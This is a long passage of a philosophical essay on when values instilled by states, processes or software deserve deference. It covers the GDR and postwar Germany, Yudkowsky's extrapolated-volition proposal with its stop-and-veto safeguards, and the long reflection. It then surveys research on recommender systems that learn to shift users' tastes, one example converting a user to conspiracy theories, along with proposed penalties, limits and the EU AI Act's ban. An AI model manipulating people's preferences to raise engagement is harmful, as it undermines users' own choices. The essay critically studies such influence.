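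The origin of a belief can't make it false, but it can show that people's holding the belief is poor evidence that it's true. The East German government would have promoted atheism just as hard whether or not God existed, so the millions of unbelievers it helped to produce add little to the case for atheism and shouldn't each be counted as separate evidence. Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument because it explains why people believe something without assuming that it is true.

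The same goes for the West. The Americans would have taught democracy in Bavaria whether or not it suited the Bavarians, so Lukas's belief in it is very weak evidence that it does. West Germans' experience of living in a democracy is better evidence, because they could have found that it worked badly. An East German who preferred the GDR's childcare to what came afterwards had used both, so her opinion also deserves consideration, even though the regime had wanted her to hold it.

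The reply also covers only one of the two grounds for deference. If we defer to people because their values are their own, we need to know whether Jana's unbelief is her own. She could be right about God without having made up her own mind.

### Cohen and the separated twins

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal and remained an egalitarian all his life. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he asked what people should think when they realise they owe their convictions to their upbringing. His example is a pair of identical twins separated at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then they realise that if they had been swapped as babies, each would now be defending the other's church.

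Cohen noticed the same thing about himself. He had studied philosophy at Oxford, where most students accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected it, as most students there did. He found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. He didn't conclude that everyone should abandon whatever their parents and teachers taught them, and he left the puzzle partly unsolved.

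Jana is in much the same position as one of the twins. She would probably believe in God if she had grown up in a Catholic village in Bavaria, and a Bavarian her age would probably not if he had grown up in Leipzig. Neither has to change their mind, but both should be less confident unless one can point to a reason the other has overlooked. Coercion makes Jana's position somewhat worse, because the GDR kept the opposing reasons from her family for forty years. But the Bavarian may also have heard only one side, if all he had was religion lessons at school.

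One objection is that this reasoning would make people doubt everything. Lukas would probably have been a Nazi if he had gone to school in 1938, and it would be absurd for that to make him less sure that Nazism was wrong. But Lukas can explain what went wrong in those schools without simply assuming that he is right. The teachers told lies about Jews that anyone can check, and the regime punished people who contradicted them. Cohen's worry is strongest when neither side can identify such a mistake in the other's education, as in many disputes about religion and some about how much the state should do.

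Cohen's answer fits the evidence best of the four. Jana and anyone observing her have reason to be less confident in a value that originated in coercion, but good reasons acquired later can restore that confidence. Cohen's answer does not by itself explain what respect others owe her. That also requires the argument based on Waldron, because people can be entitled to live by a value even if they should be less confident in it.

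### The grandmother's loss and the granddaughter's unbelief

The officials wronged Jana's grandmother by making her choose between her church and her children's education, whatever Jana's unbelief is worth. Jana's contentment does not make up for that, and she can't forgive the officials on her grandmother's behalf. A pastor's daughter who lost her place at university in 1958 still had a claim against the state in 1990, even if all her grandchildren were happy atheists by then.

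This wrong also gives nobody a claim on Jana. After 1990 the churches could fairly ask for their confiscated property and the freedom to teach, but not for the new government to force her generation back to church, because that would have been new coercion of people who had done nothing wrong.

In the West, the Americans may have had good reason to dismiss Lukas's grandfather, since a committed Nazi shouldn't be teaching children. That reason was to protect other people, so it would have held even if he had never changed his mind. The Americans also unfairly dismissed some people who had done very little. But this unfairness doesn't count against the grandchildren's belief in democracy, any more than a well-run programme would have proved that belief correct.

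### The same test for both states

Many people will feel that Lukas's values are obviously in better order than Jana's, but a pure process test allows this only if the methods that formed them differed. If the GDR had used its methods to promote liberal democracy, officials would have kept the children of communists out of university, ridiculed socialists at school assemblies, made every fourteen-year-old swear loyalty to the constitution and built a wall to stop people leaving. If nearly everyone were a sincere democrat two generations later, the test would have to discount their belief in democracy exactly as much as it discounts Jana's unbelief. Anyone who would discount only Jana's unbelief is judging the values by their content.

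In the first years after the war, the western and Soviet authorities used quite similar methods. Both controlled the press, dismissed officials and locked people up. If we judge values only by how they were formed, a Bavarian's praise for democracy in 1946 deserved no more weight than a Saxon's praise for socialism.

After 1949 the methods diverged. West Germans could buy newspapers that attacked the government, and they could emigrate. Rejecting the official view of the world did not usually put their children's schooling at risk. But the difference was one of degree, because the Federal Republic banned the Communist Party in 1956 and German law forbids Holocaust denial. There is a strong case for that law as a protection for Jews, but on Mill's reasoning it also makes Germans' agreement about the Holocaust weaker evidence than the documents and testimony on which that agreement rests.

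A loyal East German might object that the test is rigged because it rewards a free press and open borders, which are liberal values. She might also think that a press owned by rich men manipulates its readers more effectively than any party newspaper. She is right that the test isn't neutral, and Williams conceded much the same about free inquiry. But she would find it hard to defend the GDR by its own standards. Its constitutions promised freedom of religion, and the government called the *Jugendweihe* voluntary while punishing the children who stayed away.

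## Extrapolated volition and the long reflection as designed processes

The governments of the two Germanies decided which values they wanted people to hold and then looked for ways to instil them. Some recent writers have tried the reverse, designing a good process first and using it to determine which values should guide the future. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after much more learning and thought. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that people do this thinking themselves, during a long period in which nobody makes irreversible choices.

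### Fred, the diamond and what humanity would want

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that in one sense Fred wants box B, and calls this his *volition*, as opposed to his decision. *Extrapolating* a volition means working out what someone would want if they were different in certain ways. The AI Yudkowsky describes would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

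Much of the moral improvement in Yudkowsky's extrapolation comes from imagining people as closer to who they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation also imagines people growing up together, because people don't form their values in isolation.

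The AI would then look for wishes on which these improved people agree. Yudkowsky didn't mean a majority vote, since a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to take account of how unpredictable a wish is, how far it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to people as they are now. He gave several safeguards:

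- The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It should listen if our distant future selves would object to a plan, but be very reluctant to do something on their behalf that we couldn't understand.
- Where it can't predict what people would decide, it leaves their options open.
- If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it stops safely and doesn't guess.
- The extrapolated wishes can rewrite the procedure or abolish it.
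- Before the AI starts running for good, the programmers can stop it but not steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the expected outcome and answer only yes or no.

Yudkowsky was revising the plan as he wrote, and he came to doubt that the rule about agreement belonged in the starting procedure because it could make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

He also didn't want people to use the method on each other. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky says, nobody should claim to be carrying out Fred's volition over his protests. Under this rule, Augustine would have had to leave alone any Donatist who had heard his arguments and still disagreed. Yudkowsky's reason is that people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He would let an AI go further, which makes sense only if the AI has neither fault.

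### Checking the answer without choosing it

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, describes a hypothetical in which the ancient Greeks built such an AI. If they had looked at the expected outcome, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them into overruling it. But if they had refused to look, they could have missed a fatal malfunction.

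What people want might also be truly wrong. For example, 90 per cent of humanity, however well informed, might accept a world in which they could own artificial people and hurt them. Arbital suggests extrapolating what the project's contributors would want in the same way, and letting those extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on the result for humanity. If they vote no, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of anyone's outlook that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

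This is a reasonable precaution, but it brings back a content-based test, because it excludes some values for their lack of concern for others. In 2004 Yudkowsky had resisted this kind of tinkering because he thought that anyone who adjusted the procedure to get the result they considered right might as well abandon it.

The rules for combining people's wishes can matter as much as the wishes. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one rule. Under this rule, everyone bargains, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. If the other 99 per cent all want that best future, a failed negotiation has an expected value to them of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly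 worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create the hell.

Yudkowsky added that humans probably shouldn't try to implement the proposal, even after long deliberation. Arbital had already called it far too difficult for a first attempt at a powerful AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI pursue a chosen goal, and that governments should halt its development.

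### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divided humanity's future into three stages. People would first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level and build institutions to keep it there. They would then spend as long as they needed considering what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards set out to achieve it. Ord didn't expect them to give up everything else in the meantime, or to all agree.

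MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), was more specific about the conditions. He wanted a society that kept its options open, let communities try different ways of living and allowed people to move between communities. Its rules should help better arguments win, rather than richer or better-armed groups. He admitted a paradox in this, because a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

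Actual deliberation has an advantage over an AI's prediction of it because people who think a question through reach their own answer, rather than being told what they would have concluded. But if the reflection lasts a thousand years, the people who finish it will have grown up within it. Their approval would then be no better evidence for the process than pupils' gratitude is for the only school they have known.

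The economist Robin Hanson objected that somebody would have to stop everyone else from doing anything irreversible, such as settling other planets. That would take something like a world government, which might then influence the debate and be reluctant to end it. The objection is strong against a complete halt but weaker against a few narrow limits, such as a ban on amending the town charter without a second vote twenty years later.

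MacAskill has since become more cautious about where reflection would lead. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published in August 2025, he and his colleagues argued that we shouldn't count on most people converging on the right values. Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published his essay *Viatopia* in January 2026. *Why viatopia is important* quotes him describing viatopia as a state in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that we know too little about the best future to aim straight for it, and that committing permanently to today's best guesses could preserve errors we can't yet see.

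### Brandt, Railton and the informed adviser

Both proposals rely on the idea that people who knew more would have better values. Philosophers had already developed this idea in theories of what is good for a person.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, threatening or rewarding them. A desire is rational if it survives this. Brandt thought that many desires would not, including some that come from false beliefs and some that childhood deprivation has exaggerated. For example, a man who grew up poor and still hoards money might lose the desire to hoard once he fully took in that he has enough.

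In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want for them in their actual situation. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink water. What this adviser wants for Lonnie may differ from what he would want for himself. For example, if he already knew a city by heart, he wouldn't need a map, but he would want Lonnie to have one.

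Lonnie wanted to feel better all along, so his case shows that information can improve a choice of means. It is harder to show that information improves what people want for its own sake. A sadist who learns exactly what his victim feels may enjoy it more. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who thought vividly enough about what happens inside other people's bodies might lose the wish to dine in company. Losing the wish this way would hardly show that dining in company is bad.

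David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper problem in the mid-1990s. Norlin (1995) summarises such theories as requiring a person's adviser to understand the lives open to that person "both intellectually and imaginatively". Sobel asked how anyone could do this. A written description won't tell the adviser what it is like to live as an Amish farmer, so the adviser would have to live that life. But part of what it is like is never having known any other life, and an adviser who has already been a banker can't experience that. We could erase the adviser's memories before each life and restore them all at the end. But the adviser's reaction might then depend on how we restored them, and no way of doing so is clearly correct.

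Rosati argued that people also need a certain character to appreciate a life from the inside. A very cautious person and a very reckless one notice and care about different things, and nobody can be both at once. If so, there is no single informed viewpoint from which to compare their lives. She also doubted that the adviser's opinion would have any authority over us. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* attributes to her the view that the theory identified people with their current motives and so couldn't help them decide what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among those motives. This reply works for someone who already has clear ideals, but not for someone torn between two.

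Sobel also worried that an adviser with vastly greater abilities might pity the ordinary person enough to want them dead. A reader's comment on Arbital suggests allowing the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time. This is sensible and fits the most defensible version of the claim about information. We can trust an adviser who knows one or two relevant facts that we don't, but we have much less reason to trust one who knows everything, because we can't say what such a being would be like.

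### Three arguments in two orders

Ines is one of the town's great-grandchildren. She has no opinion yet on whether everyone's medical records should be public. Over three evenings she hears three arguments:

- **Consent:** a person's records reveal their life, so nobody may open them without permission, whatever the benefit to others.
- **Rescue:** public records would help doctors save lives, so the records should be open even if some people object.
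- **Habit:** people dislike exposure mainly because they are used to privacy, and in places where records have always been open hardly anyone minds.

Ines accepts an argument unless it conflicts with something she has already accepted, or she has already learned a reason to distrust its appeal.

Suppose she hears them in the order above. She has no reason to doubt Consent, so she accepts it. Rescue conflicts with it, and she concludes that saving lives doesn't entitle doctors to take what isn't theirs. Habit may be right about people's discomfort, but her objection wasn't about discomfort. She ends up valuing privacy.

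Now suppose she hears them in reverse order. She accepts Habit, and then accepts Rescue because the only thing she can see against it is an unease she has just learned to distrust. When she hears Consent, she takes it to be the same unease presented as a principle, and she ends up valuing openness.

Either way, Ines has heard every argument, believed nothing false and been free to disagree. If she goes over the arguments again, she will keep her view and be able to say what is wrong with the other side. So both values pass the test of reflective endorsement.

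Even a better reasoner who went back and reconsidered Consent in the light of Habit would have to decide whether Habit explains Consent away, and her earlier conclusions would affect how that looked to her. We also can't settle the question by trying every order and taking the most common result. Of the six possible orders, only the two that begin with Consent lead to privacy, but that tally would change if we added another argument against openness, so it depends partly on who drew up the list.

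Order also affects real people's moral judgments. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders, and found that the order influenced both their verdicts and the general principles they then endorsed. In a later study, encouraging philosophers to reflect did not remove the effect. These were brief questionnaires, so they don't show that years of discussion would be equally sensitive to order.

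### Carlsmith on choosing how to reflect

If different ways of reflecting lead to different values, someone has to choose which way to use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this choice already expresses values. He considers a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might regard reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would probably call it an education. In this case, choosing between an ideal person who has read everything and one who avoids corrupting influences means favoring either egoism or altruism.

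Carlsmith sees no neutral way to settle this. A person's values can still conflict once they know all the facts, so requiring full information isn't enough, though it looks neutral. We could also require calm or empathy, but then we would need a reason to trust calm people more than angry ones. We could let people choose a procedure by their present standards, but those may conflict or be mistaken. Or we could ask which procedure they would approve of after going through it, but Beth's brainwashers could have made her approve of brainwashing.

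One reply is that most sensible procedures may lead to similar results. Yudkowsky hoped so, but he accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and didn't much mind as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That condition relies on a prior sense of what makes a place good to live in, so the process alone no longer identifies the right values.

A better reply is that different procedures can rule out the same things while supporting different views of what is best. Hardly any way of improving Ines's judgment would make her want to torture cats, even if it changed her view of medical records. This supports Yudkowsky's idea of requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Another suggestion is to improve people in small steps, starting with obvious problems such as exhaustion or ignorance, and let them choose each further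 step. This seems wise at the start, but the later steps may still depend on the earlier ones, as they did for Ines.

Carlsmith concludes that we should treat our idealized selves as advisers and take responsibility for deciding which of them to trust. Yudkowsky made a similar point about his own plan: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." People who are sure that cruelty is wrong could lose something important by deferring to a process they don't fully understand, though people without firm convictions may lose little.

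### Karnofsky and the leanings of the future

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2022 that people aim for ethical views that would still look good after much more moral progress. Ordinary moral opinion once approved of slavery and of hanging people for homosexuality, so some of today's opinions are probably mistaken too.

Critics answered that values merely change. People today see progress because older values have moved towards their own, while a devout Christian from 1400 would see decline. Many societies have also stopped giving moral weight to ancestors and sacred animals, so moral history isn't only the widening circle of concern that people often describe.

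In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replied that by progress he means changes that his readers would themselves count as improvements, for example because they resulted from better knowledge and reasoning, rather than whatever opinions come next. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after learning and reflecting more.

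Deferring to later people because they know more answers the charge of deferring to fashion, but it also means that the date no longer matters. A later generation that had burned its libraries would deserve no deference. Still, later people can usually see how earlier ideas turned out, while nobody in 1930 could study the results of Nazi rule. Some changes in values also come from correcting factual errors, such as the belief in witches. These are reasons to expect later people to be right about some things, but they have to be checked case by case.

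### Signs that a deliberation went well

The town's founders could judge the great-grandchildren's debate by criteria that most people on both sides would accept in advance. They can't judge it by whether it favours privacy, because the debate is meant to settle that question.

They could divide the residents at random into groups that hear the same arguments in different orders from different speakers. If nearly all the groups reached the same conclusion, that conclusion, unlike Ines's, would probably not depend on the order of the arguments. The groups might still share a mistake or a fear, so their agreement would be good evidence only if people could also dissent safely. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls offer a partial model. Organizers give a random sample of citizens balanced briefing materials, survey them before and after they talk, and often compare them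 with people who did not take part.

The founders could also ask people on each side to state the other side's case, and let their opponents say whether it was accurate. They could test everyone on facts that both sides accept, such as how often blackmailers have used stolen records. Doing badly on these tests would be a reason to distrust the result, though doing well wouldn't prove that anyone's values were right. Finally, they could ask everyone again after some years of open criticism, as the authorities could have done with Augustine's converts.

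Like free inquiry, these checks aren't wholly neutral, but they don't favour privacy over openness. The founders could write them into the charter before anyone knows how the debate will turn out. If they waited for the result, they might mistake an unwelcome answer for a faulty process, as Arbital's Greeks did.

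## Recommender systems and formal tests for shifts in what people want

Yudkowsky's AI and the long reflection are still hypothetical, but billions of people already use software that may change what they want. A *recommender system* chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees next. The company that runs it mostly wants people to keep watching, and any change in their tastes or values is usually a side effect.

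Nora Ammann's example is Finley, who has no opinion of jazz until a recommender system starts showing him or her videos about how wonderful it is. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz. Unlike Daniel, Finley didn't set out to appreciate the music, and the feed's design probably reflects the company's financial interests more than Finley's interests. Such feeds can also encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to stop and think. But nobody drugged Finley, as the cult did Elsa, and Finley could have closed the app. Ammann finds the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

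A friend could talk through Finley's case in detail. Nobody can do that for every user of a large platform, so computer scientists have looked for tests that software could apply.

### How a feed can gain by changing its users

Engineers train a recommender to raise some measure of engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Traditional systems choose whatever the user is most likely to want next. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a growing trend towards systems that maximize engagement over a long period instead. They warn that these systems can increase engagement by changing users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. For instance, there may be more videos on one subject than on another, and people with strong tastes may watch more than people with mild ones.

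Suppose Finley uses the app for two evenings, and each evening the feed shows either cookery or jazz. On the first evening, Finley would watch for 50 minutes if the feed showed cookery and 20 minutes if it showed jazz. An evening of cookery doesn't change these tastes. After an evening of jazz, Finley would watch 90 minutes of jazz on the second evening but only 10 minutes of cookery.

A system that plans one evening at a time shows cookery twice and gets 100 minutes. A system that plans for both evenings shows jazz twice and gets 20 + 90 = 110. The second system loses 30 minutes on the first evening but gains 40 on the second, and it would gain another 40 every evening after that. Training favors whichever sequence of videos produces the larger total, so this can happen without anyone at the company intending it and without the software having any concept of taste.

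Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyzed a simple class of cases in which a system can permanently change a person's tastes. They proved that if the changed person would give the system a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change.

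Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem. A system that optimizes only for the next click may favor clickbait, which gets clicks but gradually makes users distrust the feed. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

To measure how much the feed changed Finley, we need a baseline. Suppose that after an evening of shuffled videos, half cookery and half jazz, Finley would watch 40 minutes of cookery or 30 of jazz. The jazz feed left Finley wanting 60 more minutes of jazz and 30 fewer of cookery than this baseline. This difference is the *induced preference shift*. If we had compared Finley's final tastes with the original ones, we would also have attributed to the feed 10 minutes of interest in jazz that the shuffled videos would have produced anyway.

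### Penalizing departures from a safe shift

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating how a new recommender would change people's tastes before a company releases it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to infer people's tastes and how those tastes change. They then use the model to simulate how the same users' tastes would change with the new recommender.

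The researchers list a few *safe shifts* that they trust not to be especially harmful and treat large departures from these as a warning, without trying to define a bad shift. One candidate is no change at all. Another is how a user's tastes would develop naturally, which ideally means how they would develop if the user could take in all the available content and had full control over the process. Since no such user exists, the researchers use a feed of random items instead.

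Let uₜ be the user's tastes at time t, and vₜ the tastes the same user would have had at that time after a safe shift. Let r(u, xₜ) be the value that someone with tastes u gets from xₜ, the item the user actually chose. The distance between the two courses is the expected value of

D = Σ [r(uₜ, xₜ) − r(vₜ, xₜ)].

D measures how much more the user likes what they watched than they would have if their tastes had developed safely. If we use minutes as a rough measure of value, the jazz feed scores (20 − 20) + (90 − 30) = 60 for Finley, and the cookery feed scores (50 − 50) + (50 − 40) = 10.

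A company can also train a system to keep these distances small. Instead of maximizing engagement alone, the system maximizes the expected value of

Σ [r(uₜ, xₜ) + a · r(u₀, xₜ) + b · r(vₜ, xₜ)],

where u₀ is the user's initial tastes, vₜ now stands for tastes under the random feed, and the weights a and b determine how much each counts. With both weights set to 1, the jazz feed gets 110 + 40 + 50 = 200 and the cookery feed gets 100 + 100 + 90 = 290, so the system now shows cookery.

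Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. An ordinary long-term system moved the users' tastes far from where they started and bunched them together, and a short-term system did the same to a lesser degree. With the penalty, the long-term system's engagement score fell about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, but the value of what users watched, judged by their initial tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Results were nearly as good when the researchers trained the system on simulated choices from a model that had learned only from past behaviour.

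This is good evidence that the method can work, but not that real feeds do what the simulated one did. The researchers deliberately designed the simulation to reward changing people's tastes. They also acknowledge that by "preferences" they mean whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, so the method measures passing wants better than lasting values. A company that used the method would also have to accept the loss of engagement.

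Evidence from real platforms is less direct. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two experiments on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, altering people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being, though they also followed the news less. Both experiments suggest that platforms influence people, but neither tested whether a system trained for long-term engagement learns to change users' values. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that outsiders need permission from a system's owners to test this, and that owners rarely give it because the results might damage their reputation.

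### Whether the user wanted to change

A random feed is an odd stand-in for natural conditions, because hardly anyone would choose one and it influences people too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, sometimes even when the recommendations are random.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think penalizing the wrong kind of shift is promising but object to this way of doing it, because some people welcome the change a feed causes. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, since so much good cooking seems to depend on them. A feed of mushroom recipes that brought about this change would help that person, but the penalty would still apply.

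They conclude that a recommender has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add what they call *preference-change preferences*, which are about how one's preferences are changed. For example, a man might be glad to lose his racist instincts through friendship or argument but object to losing them through hidden messages in the videos he watches.

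This is an improvement because it lets us distinguish Daniel from Elsa without a baseline. Daniel wanted to appreciate jazz and chose how to go about it. It helps less with Finley, who had no preference about whether to love jazz.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. That would give Finley a choice. But they admit that a recommender might get around this safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences first. After a month of videos that portray people who don't care for music as shallow, Finley might gladly agree to more jazz. Beth's brainwashers could have gotten her consent the same way, by first changing her views on what a philosopher ought to be.

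### Scoring a system by tastes it can change

Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. In their model, a person is at each moment in some cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The system takes n steps. Each step eₜ consists of the situation, what the system does and what happens next, and it may change both the person's state and the world. R(θ, eₜ) is how much a person in state θ values that step.

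A system is usually trained to maximize the expected total of R over all the steps. If θ can change, someone must also decide whose judgment counts. Finley's two evenings show how much depends on that decision. In the table, the shuffled feed represents having no system, and P₀ is the probability of each state in that case. The table also assumes that Finley's tastes don't change again after the second evening.

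| Preferences that count | What the system maximizes | Jazz feed | Cookery feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Σ R(θₜ, eₜ) | 110 | 100 |
| Final | Σ R(θₙ, eₜ) | 180 | 100 |
| Initial | Σ R(θ₀, eₜ) | 40 | 100 |
| Natural-shift | Σ P₀(θₜ = θ) · R(θ, eₜ), over all t and θ | 50 | 90 |

Using *current preferences* permits manipulation whenever the changed person is easier to please, though it seems fair because people judge each moment by what they want at the time. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates his first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. The total is positive by the third step, so the system does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement in effect use this standard.

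Using *final preferences* would let people judge with hindsight, which often improves judgment. But it gives a system even more freedom to manipulate, because Bob's original objection no longer counts at all. The system scores higher by converting him even if it has only one step. Augustine's appeal to his converts' gratitude has the same weakness.

Judging a system by users' *initial preferences* seems to remove the incentive to change what they want, since the system isn't rewarded for satisfying new tastes. But it can also block growth. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the engineers record his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he begins to have doubts. Using initial preferences can also lead to changes that nobody enjoys. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it would make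 him unhappy. A system that acts on this preference will encourage him until he becomes a poet, and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate the life.

Under *natural-shift preferences*, the system serves the preferences people would have developed without it, so it doesn't freeze them as they were. But it gets no credit for helping people develop better preferences than those. If Finley would never have discovered jazz alone, an app that taught Finley to love it would get almost no credit. The standard doesn't rule out influence either, because Derek might have kept longing to be a poet if the system had left him alone.

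The paper also compares other standards. A system could look only one step ahead, which still allows clickbait. It could serve people's current preferences without changing how those preferences would have developed in its absence, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves it unable to do anything. Or engineers could choose one privileged state θ* and maximize Σ R(θ*, eₜ), which requires someone to decide what goes into θ*. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a proposal of this kind.

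The last standard, which Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a system to act only if, in every state θ they could reach, the person would judge the result at least as good as inaction. For each θ, the expected total of R(θ, eₜ) must be no lower with the system than without it. Among the policies that pass, engineers pick one that they can't improve for any θ without making it worse for another.

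This protects Bob, whose unconverted self would object to the conversion. But it permits little, as Finley's case illustrates. By the original tastes, two evenings of jazz are worth 40 minutes, compared with 70 for two evenings of shuffled videos, so the jazz feed fails. The cookery feed fails too, because a jazz lover would value two evenings of cookery at 20 minutes and the shuffled videos at 100. The jazz lover can veto cookery even if no such person will exist unless the system creates one. Likewise, a bigot could veto a programme that would cure his bigotry, even if he would be grateful afterwards.

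Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe a case in which the influence on Bob was good teaching that he resented at first. Many people would approve of that influence, so no formula that uses only those numbers can tell teaching from indoctrination. They suggest that letting people rate the change itself, as well as what they watch, might capture more of what matters. Those ratings would reflect the preferences that Franklin and Ashton describe, but there is a risk that a system could change those preferences too.

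### Limits on influence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made a more radical argument in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: engineers should stop treating preferences as the target and instead hold each system to standards that suit its social role. Everyone affected should help to set those standards. We might expect a video feed to behave like a good librarian, who suggests books without trying to make readers depend on suggestions. This seems sensible for obvious abuses, but librarians also disagree about how far to improve their readers' taste.

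More recent work mostly still relies on preferences but limits how a system may change them. Kanwal and Tran think that requiring every possible self to agree would often lead to inaction, and that a system can't avoid influencing people anyway. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. Under their proposal, a system may pursue a person's well-being only within certain limits, including a limit on how much conflict it creates between the layers. It could create such conflict by satisfying a momentary craving at the expense of something the person has cared about for years, for example. This limit comes closer to protecting values than any test based on viewing time.

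Another of their conditions is that the person should endorse the whole course of events at the end. On its own, this has the same flaw as final preferences, since a thorough enough manipulator will get the endorsement. The July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment* also caps influence directly. At each step, engineers measure the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline. Each step has a maximum distance, and the total has a budget. The maximum would stop an app from making Finley obsessed overnight, and the budget would stop it from doing so in small steps over a year.

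The caps don't depend on anyone's approval, so a system can't escape them by making people grateful. But they would restrict a good teacher as much as a cult, and somebody has to choose the numbers and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran call their framework a sketch, and it isn't yet a working system. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* is more modest. It compares recommendation policies by how well they serve users and how far they make users' opinions drift in the short and long term, which at least shows the trade-off to whoever has to choose a policy.

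All these tests become harder to use when people grow up with the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the changing preferences of a whole society. Suppose the town's great-grandchildren have watched personalized feeds since they were two, and most of them think privacy is shameful. They had no opinion of privacy at two, so the only initial preferences available are the founders', and using those would lock in the founders' view. The feeds helped produce the great-grandchildren's final preferences. Applying the natural-shift standard would require a town without feeds, and there may be none left.

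The founders could create a rough baseline by requiring the company to give some randomly chosen households a feed that doesn't learn from what they watch. If children in those households grew up valuing privacy much more than their classmates did, the town would know that personalization had made a difference. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because children from both groups would talk to each other at school.

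### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids

Lawmakers have had to draw a line without waiting for a formula. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that are illegal, and one of them is harmful manipulation. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, divides this ban into conditions that must all hold:

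- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The law also requires that the distortion work by "appreciably impairing" people's "ability to make an informed decision". It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so a court, like a computer scientist, needs a baseline for comparison.

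According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if there is no intention to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in its text. A company would therefore not be excused just because it only wanted more viewing time. This matters for recommenders, which may learn to influence people without anyone planning it.

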